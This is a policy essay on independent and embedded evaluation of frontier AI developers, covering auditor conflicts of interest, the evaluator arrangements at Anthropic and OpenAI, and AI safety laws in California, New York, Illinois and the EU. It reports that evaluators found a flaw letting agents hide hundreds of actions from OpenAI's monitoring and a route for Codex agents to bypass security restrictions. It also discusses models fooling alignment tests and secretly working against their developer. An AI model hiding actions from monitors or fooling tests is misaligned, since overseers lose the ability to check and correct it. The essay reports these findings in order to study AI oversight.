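OpenAI has published its own guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations, which includes requirements for assessors' methods. It covers the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when its harness condensed earlier work without losing important details, so an assessor using a simpler harness would have underestimated the danger. Giving a model more computing power during a test can also change the result a great deal.

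This advice is sound, and it isn't self-serving in the obvious way, because a company that wanted its model to look harmless would prefer a weak harness. But following it makes assessors more dependent on the developer, which usually knows best how to get good results from its own model. An assessor could publish results from both its own harness and the developer's so readers can compare them.

### The money problem

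The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the standard example of the danger of auditors depending on their clients. In 2000, it earned about $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that concealed the scale of Enron's debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

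Andersen could expect to lose $52 million a year if it upset Enron badly enough, so it didn't need a bonus to give a favourable opinion. A ban on payments that depend on the findings, which both the open letter and the GovAI paper include, would have changed little. The letter's ban on other significant business would have removed $27 million of this, leaving Andersen with $25 million to lose. The signatories seem to have noticed the remaining problem, because they also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but they don't say where it would come from.

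Evaluators of AI companies already face conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

Assessors can also rely on donations instead of fees, as METR does. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That makes it much harder for a company to put financial pressure on METR, but a company can still refuse to let METR's staff back in. Donors may also have opinions about AI risk, and an assessor that needs their next grant could feel pressure to find danger.

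Apollo Research bars any staff member with a financial interest in a company, such as shares, from taking part in that company's evaluation. The rule doesn't address the conflict of interest when the evaluating organisation itself needs the company's next contract.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would support assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money. The article calls donations unpredictable and insufficient to support a large group of assessors. The $71 million METR raised suggests that one well-known organisation can raise plenty, but it is weak evidence about whether ten others could.

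Pooling would weaken any single company's ability to punish an assessor. Suppose five companies, including Larkfield, each pay $20 million a year into the fund, and an assessor receives $10 million of the total. If Larkfield stopped paying after a harsh report and the fund cut every grant by 20%, the assessor would lose $2 million. Under a direct contract with Larkfield, it could lose all $10 million.

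The fund would still leave assessors dependent on the industry as a whole. If an assessor showed that a monitoring method used by all five companies misses half of dangerous behaviour, all five would have a reason to want a friendlier assessor the next year. If the companies that started the fund also controlled it, they would jointly choose their own judges. Independent trustees and multi-year grants would reduce the companies' influence over assessors.

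Voluntary contributions would also let a sixth company pay nothing and still benefit when customers came to trust AI companies in general. A compulsory levy would solve that, but it would require a law. American law requires public companies to pay for the board that oversees their auditors. But auditors still collect their fees from the companies they audit, so the reforms that followed Enron didn't remove the original conflict of interest.

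### Boards, licences and inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, writes auditing standards, registers the firms that may audit public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Before then, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other, which didn't prevent Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits are. Either measure would let someone check whether an audit labelled AAL-2 deserved its label.

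A standing board could also revise rules faster than committees at ISO and IEC, which take years to agree on a text. With its own staff, it could change an auditing rule within weeks of learning that models could get around a test. It could reduce costs too, as the NTIA suggested.

The paper also makes a weaker recommendation, for an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist certificates. It gives the job of setting this up to the "AI evaluation ecosystem", which largely means the assessors themselves. That could work as a start, because few other people know enough to examine an evaluator. But it resembles the system of mutual review that American accountants had before 2002. Assessors would be judging their collaborators and, as money for this work grows, their competitors.

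Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can do this work, so any accreditor would have trouble using its strongest power, withdrawing accreditation. If only four assessors could examine a developer's training methods and the accreditor found that one had softened its reports, withdrawing that assessor's accreditation would remove a quarter of the supply, perhaps in the middle of several assessments. The accreditor might settle for a warning, and the assessors would know that this was likely. Training more assessors would therefore make discipline more credible as well as shortening the queue for assessments.

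The same shortage makes strict rules on personal conflicts difficult. Many people who can judge how a company trains its models learned to do it at an AI company. Charnock and colleagues reject a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to developers and prefer disclosure, with limits that depend on the connection. Their approach seems right for someone who left a company five years ago without shares, but much less convincing for someone who left last month and still owns shares.

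### Whether anyone can certify a model as safe

Licensing auditors is only useful if they can measure what they are supposed to judge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the science too young for independent evaluations to act as a "certification" that a system is safe. It still thinks these evaluations are critical because they verify companies' claims and encourage developers to do better.

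*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the policy organisation Fathom, says evaluation is difficult partly because evaluators often can't see how a model reached its answer, and because the methods they can use depend on the access they receive.

A Redwood Research post on alignment assessments argues that an assessor who finds no sign of bad intentions needs some reason to think the tests would have found them. The assessor could show that the model isn't capable of fooling the tests, or researchers could train bad behaviour into similar models and see whether the tests catch it. According to the post, neither kind of evidence is strong at the moment, because models are becoming more capable of fooling tests and planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that develops by itself.

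This is a good argument against a certificate for models. If Larkfield displayed one, customers would assume somebody had established that the model was safe, which nobody knows how to do. It is a weaker argument against accrediting assessors. A board could already check whether an assessor controls its own reports, who pays it, and whether its staff own shares in the companies they examine.

A board could also test skill by giving several assessors a model with a hidden flaw and seeing who found it. Redwood's objection would still apply, so an assessor who found eight planted flaws out of ten couldn't claim to catch 80% of real ones. But the board would have good reason to worry about an assessor who found none.

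A board could also inspect assessors' security without any progress in the science. Assessors who can reach unreleased models and confidential records are attractive targets. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers have to take its word, much as they take a developer's word about its own models.

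## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began agreeing terms with evaluators who would work inside the companies. Both chief executives had promised employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of staff doing similar work. Anthropic has come close to this for one evaluator, while OpenAI's terms are much narrower.

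Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his promise on 12 September, in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behaved as intended. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day that his company would do the same. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

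### Accenture at Anthropic

Six days later, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff.

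Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That investment isn't a fee for examining Claude, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture can work for other developers and that Anthropic planned to add more evaluators within weeks.

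Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, Accenture didn't have the access Anthropic had described. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had set up three tiers of evaluators, and that only METR had reached the highest, which gives employee-like access.

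### METR's terms at Anthropic

Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited a person familiar with Anthropic's talks who said the company had recently become more open. Another source said disputes arose because information a company treats as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds a training method that halves its costs but makes its models worse at showing their reasoning. An evaluator would want to warn people about the method, which Larkfield would want to keep secret.

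METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it aims to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR also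 works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, but the exception could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the written reasoning would then catch less, and METR would need to know about the design to understand why.

METR can publish its findings about the level of risk, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. These terms are much better than those of METR's earlier 2026 reviews, which Anthropic could have blocked. METR also promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.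 METR pays for the work itself, and press reports give no end date.

The rest of METR also can't see what the six-person team is doing, and that includes researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely but mistakes harder to catch. GovAI's researchers suggested that evaluators' colleagues outside the company check their findings, but METR's other staff can't easily do that without seeing the evidence.

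Anthropic, like GovAI, compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

By 23 November, METR had not attributed any of its listed reports to the embedded team. It describes its October and November reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report as external, and doesn't state in its summaries whether the reviewers used the new access.

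### SecureBio and the lower tiers

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR's tier has employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

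SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

As a result, METR can criticise Anthropic's work on misalignment without permission, but SecureBio needs permission to publish criticism of Anthropic's work on biological weapons. Anthropic has good reason to be careful about biology, because some details could help an attacker. But it could redact those details, as it does with METR, without controlling whether SecureBio's conclusions are published.

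The tiers also give evaluators a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether to promote an evaluator to the second tier after reading its first review. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the requirements for each tier and explaining every refusal. It has already named four general requirements for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio can't meet the last requirement until Anthropic allows it to publish freely.

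### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a small version of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the premises.

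The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise.

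Two people found all this in three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators see internal code. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

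### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its embedded assessments. The work focuses on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains models and uses them internally. OpenAI said the work would support the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

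OpenAI gave each assessor a different job, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports |
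| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Samples of earlier versions of the model, and records from its training, testing and monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
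| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after a model's main training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redactions |

OpenAI said all the assessors could publish their findings after it redacted confidential information. It isn't clear from the announcement or the press coverage who pays Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, or how long any assessor except Apollo will stay.

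Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, in two stages. Apollo is testing four claims about subversion and will write two reports, one on the claim about training and one on the other three. Both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This improves on the summer pilot, in which the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own. But readers could still receive a conclusion without the evidence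 for it, and would then have to trust Apollo.

OpenAI described its arrangement with METR in tentative terms, writing that it "intends" to conduct two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, and had "preliminarily agreed" to the second. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI limited the alignment assessment to a single training run, so METR can't follow a problem from that run into OpenAI's other projects.

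Goodfire is the least like an independent judge. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like" contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also relayed a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. Declining is some evidence of independence, but a company that sells an interpretability platform still has an interest in staying on good terms with a major AI developer.

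### The attestation rule

Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. It needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming the information or evidence that lets Apollo establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose evaluators at Larkfield work under the same rule. An engineer tells them that staff switched off a monitor for three days in March because its false alarms were slowing a training run. If the system logs show that the monitor was off, the evaluators can publish this without Larkfield's confirmation. If Larkfield has deleted the logs or won't share them, the evaluators have to ask it for an attestation. If Larkfield refuses, they can report the refusal and explain that they can't conclude the monitor ran throughout training. They can't publish the engineer's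 account.

The rule is sensible because the engineer might have misremembered the dates or repeated a rumour, and a public report shouldn't present that as established fact. An attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement. If Larkfield confirmed that the monitor had stayed on and a log later showed otherwise, the company couldn't blame the evaluators.

But the rule gives the company the most control over facts nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore an alarm. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked, especially if only three people knew about the monitor. An engineer who realises this may keep quiet. The right to disclose a refusal helps only if the evaluators can say what the company refused to confirm. Readers would worry if they knew that Larkfield would not confirm its monitor ran throughout March, but they would learn almost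 nothing from "Larkfield declined one attestation".

OpenAI also limits who can talk to Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but it does little for an employee with a concern that management doesn't know about, because OpenAI would find out about the conversation before it started.

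### The granted terms and the open letter

The table compares the open letter's five conditions with the three arrangements whose terms are best known. "Unclear" means the published terms don't settle the question.

| Condition in the open letter | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial control, and no significant conflicts of interest | Met on the published terms, though critics dispute METR's independence | Unmet, because the companies do other business together | Partly met: Apollo writes the reports, but needs attestation for some facts |
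| Several evaluators, with different expertise and freedom to disagree | Partly met: only METR has the deepest access | Partly met, for the same reason | Partly met: OpenAI has four assessors, all working on alignment and safeguards |
| Openness about methods and terms, limited redactions, and a direct line to the board | Partly met: redactions are narrow, but access to the board is unclear | Unclear | Partly met: OpenAI can redact evidence, and access to the board is unclear |
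| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives bad findings | Partly met: METR has its own funding, but its legal protection is unclear | Unmet on funding, since Anthropic pays directly | Unclear |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work, except for customer data | Partly met: Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture and legal material | Unmet as of 15 October | Unmet: OpenAI selects the models and the staff |

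METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, although it fully meets only one. Anthropic could easily close some of the gaps, at almost no commercial cost, by promising not to sue METR over findings reached by reasonable methods and by letting the team speak to the board without management present. Sharing the architecture would be harder, because a leak could help a competitor.

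Neither company does well on the second condition, which concerns the company as a whole. OpenAI has more assessors than Anthropic, but none of them is assigned to examine biological weapons in this phase. Anthropic has a specialist in biological risks but can stop that specialist from publishing. At either company, an embedded evaluator could report freely on one danger while outsiders learned little about another.

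### OpenAI's promise of employee-like access

Critics of OpenAI's programme mainly compared it with Altman's own words. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack could help in a similar way by showing them disagreements that nobody had thought to mention.

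Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving, in many cases, each member of the assessors' teams and the staff they talk to, and for giving each assessor different terms, with very different amounts of time and access. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't a neutral observer, but the restrictions it describes match those that Apollo published.

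It makes sense for assessors to have different terms of access, since Goodfire needs to see a model's internal workings and Transluce needs OpenAI's test results. The stronger complaint is about who decides what each assessor needs. An OpenAI safety researcher who found something strange in one project could presumably ask a colleague about it without first getting that colleague put on a list. Apollo's evaluators can't, so "employee-like" describes their access poorly.

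OpenAI answered that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking key safety claims.

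OpenAI is right that no formal standard exists, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But Altman's promise can be checked without one, because OpenAI knows what its employees can see and can tell whether an evaluator can read the same messages as a safety researcher. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic give METR much broader access a month earlier. The lack of a standard is a better excuse for the details, such as how long a company should have to request redactions.

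The promise that access will deepen is harder to assess. OpenAI's terms improved between the summer pilot and November, at least for Apollo, which can discuss redactions and will publish two reports instead of a broad summary. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners when, in his view, nobody was forcing it to. He also thought the programme failed to meet Altman's commitment, but hoped it would be a step towards meeting it. Outsiders would find the promise easier to believe if OpenAI published a date for the next phase and listed the access it intended to add.

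### Three dismissals

In early October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

When OpenAI announced the four agreements, Korbak wrote that the September promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job. The terms that OpenAI and Apollo published support his main point, and Korbak had seen from inside what outside investigators needed, although his recent dismissal by OpenAI may have inclined him to think badly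 of the company.

The public radio report covers OpenAI's defence of the assessment programme but not its reasons for dismissing the three. It also doesn't quote any of them as saying they were dismissed for supporting outside evaluators. The timing raises the question of whether OpenAI retaliated against them, but it is no basis for concluding that it did.

The dismissals still matter for embedded evaluation, whatever the reasons were. Evaluators depend on employees who know where the problems are and are willing to discuss them. If staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that helping outsiders could get them fired, they will be more careful about what they say, and an evaluator may never know what they left out. OpenAI could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish employees for speaking honestly to evaluators.

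### Accenture's ties to Anthropic

The dispute over Accenture's independence is straightforward because its ties to Anthropic are public. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies have a joint business group, which is the kind of tie the open letter warns against. A harsh report on Claude could frighten customers the two companies serve together, so Accenture would have a reason to soften it even if its fee were guaranteed.

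The arrangement also may not fully meet Anthropic's own requirements. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators of its most advanced models should have no stake in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but that may be less true of Faculty, the unit that will do the evaluating.

Accenture is still worth involving. It knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice, which a research nonprofit may not, and it can hire and train enough people to ease the shortage of qualified evaluators. These advantages don't make it independent, so its work would be more useful as extra testing than as the final judgement on Anthropic's safety.

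### David Sacks and METR's money

METR's independence is harder to judge. The Straits Times reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned it because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

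METR received its first large institutional grant through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. Other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and charities such as the Sijbrandij Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* also names the UK AI Security Institute as a supporter. METR also depends on AI companies for some of the model access and tokens it uses.

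Accenture has a clearer conflict of interest than METR and far more money behind it. METR announced $71 million in commitments in August, while Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest a combined $2 billion. If they spread that evenly over five years, they would invest $400 million a year, and METR's commitments would cover about two months of it.

In its reply, METR answers only part of the criticism. A ban on donations from Anthropic's executives and employees still allows donations from investors who are neither. METR also doesn't address personal ties, such as friendships between its staff and Anthropic's. It could address the concern about investors by publishing how much each major donor gave and whether that donor holds shares in an AI company. Personal ties are harder to deal with because the field is small, although METR could bar people from assessing close friends' work.

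In its first three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, METR criticised the evidence but agreed with the overall conclusion each time. That agreement could be a sign of friendliness towards Anthropic, or the models may not have been very dangerous. METR's embedded team will provide a better test, because Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes.

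## How informal judgements enter law

Lawmakers have begun to give informal judgements some legal force, although evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only by invitation. California, New York and the European Union have based official rules on companies' voluntary safety frameworks. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and California is preparing to register and approve AI auditors. Outside assessments can also become evidence in court cases against developers.

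### From company policy to statute

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The legislature gave its reasons in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

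A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the dangers of internal use. It must describe its approach to each subject, but the law doesn't prescribe one.

One of the ten subjects closely resembles a process that OpenAI had published five months earlier. Illinois later used the same words as California:

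| Text | Whether safeguards are enough | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | An advisory group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Some protections must be in place before "large-scale internal deployment" |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | The developer describes how it approaches reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model | The same review applies to a decision to "use it extensively internally" |
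| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Same wording as California | Same wording as California |

The resemblance doesn't prove that California's drafters worked from OpenAI's text, since other developers had similar processes. But the law clearly adopted the practice, without most of the detail. OpenAI names the group that gives advice and the person who decides, while California lets each developer choose its own reviewers. Neither text sets a level at which safeguards become adequate. If SB 53 applied to Larkfield, the invented developer, the company could satisfy this part of the law by publishing and following its rule that a filter must block 95% of harmful requests, or a rule that set the target at 80%.

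Under the law, California's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty when a company breaks its own rule. This is why the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, as well as a promise, over GPT-5.3-Codex. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek these penalties, though employees who suffer retaliation for reporting concerns can also sue.

California also set its own definition of catastrophe, with a much lower threshold than OpenAI's, so a developer can't comply by planning only for the largest disasters. SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Many small frauds would not count, even if their combined harm passed that threshold. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,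 carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

Companies can still weaken their frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can release a model under a weaker rule before publishing either. The developer does not have to convince anyone outside the company that the change is justified.

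### New York moves towards California

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it before it took effect. The governor signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, the state adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

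Both legislatures declare, in almost identical text, that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (the wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). That sentence is about adequacy, since due care depends on the size of the risk. But in both states it is only a statement of intent, and the duties that follow mostly require developers to write, publish and obey a framework.

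New York could eventually go further by issuing rules on what a framework must achieve. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office would need to hire people able to write such rules.

Josephine Schwab, a governance researcher and former fellow of the Midas Project, argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that the office currently lacks the expertise. She also points out that a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, so it can comply by hiring either rigorous evaluators or consultants who merely complete a checklist. Like the critics of SB 53, she warns that penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that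 promise little.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Lawmakers in New York and California had considered compulsory audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law included a third-party audit, which was dropped from the final version. California's enacted law does not require annual independent audits, but LegiPlex's *Senate Bill 53*, a bill tracker's summary, still describes them, probably because an earlier version of the bill required them.

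Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state unique in requiring them. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with that section, which covers the same ten subjects as SB 53 and includes the duties to publish, report and tell the truth. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing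 standards and best practices" and have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

These criteria suit an accountant, who can check whether Larkfield published a framework, ran the trials it described and gave its safety chief the power to delay a release. Schwab wanted four kinds of assessment: whether a company follows its framework, whether its test results can be reproduced, whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack, and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois clearly requires only the first.

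The ban on false statements can still bring adequacy into an audit. Section 10 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of compliance with it has to cover such statements. Larkfield met its 95% target, but its safety chief also claimed that malicious users would get no meaningful help, even though they can keep trying. An auditor could report that claim as a material deviation.

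Larkfield would have a defence, because the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. To decide what was reasonable, an auditor or a court would probably ask what other developers and outside evaluators knew about repeated attempts at the time. If METR or the UK AI Security Institute had already published on the problem, Larkfield could hardly claim that nobody had thought of it. Informal judgements may therefore influence the law more through the word "reasonable" than through any clause about frameworks.

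Auditors may not read their job this broadly. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to stay with the checklist. Illinois forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payments that depend on the result, but the auditor can still lose the fee, as Arthur Andersen could. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two run a joint business group.

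The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But to protect secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and make the auditor read the materials on its premises, and an auditor who has to check 1,000 filter trials from memory will miss things.

The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Illinois gives auditors no right to say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as METR can at Anthropic. The Act is unclear about whether officials can read the unredacted report. It gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions", but another clause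 protects any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests.

The main advantage of the Illinois audit is that a developer can't quietly withdraw from it, as companies could from METR's pilot. In 2028, a large developer will have to publish an auditor's report even if its results are bad.

### External evaluators under the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives outsiders a different role. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, much as SB 53 does. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them.

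Signatories also promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for the most serious dangers, in addition to their own tests. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception is understandable while so few organisations can do the work, but a company might qualify for it by offering terms that evaluators won't accept.

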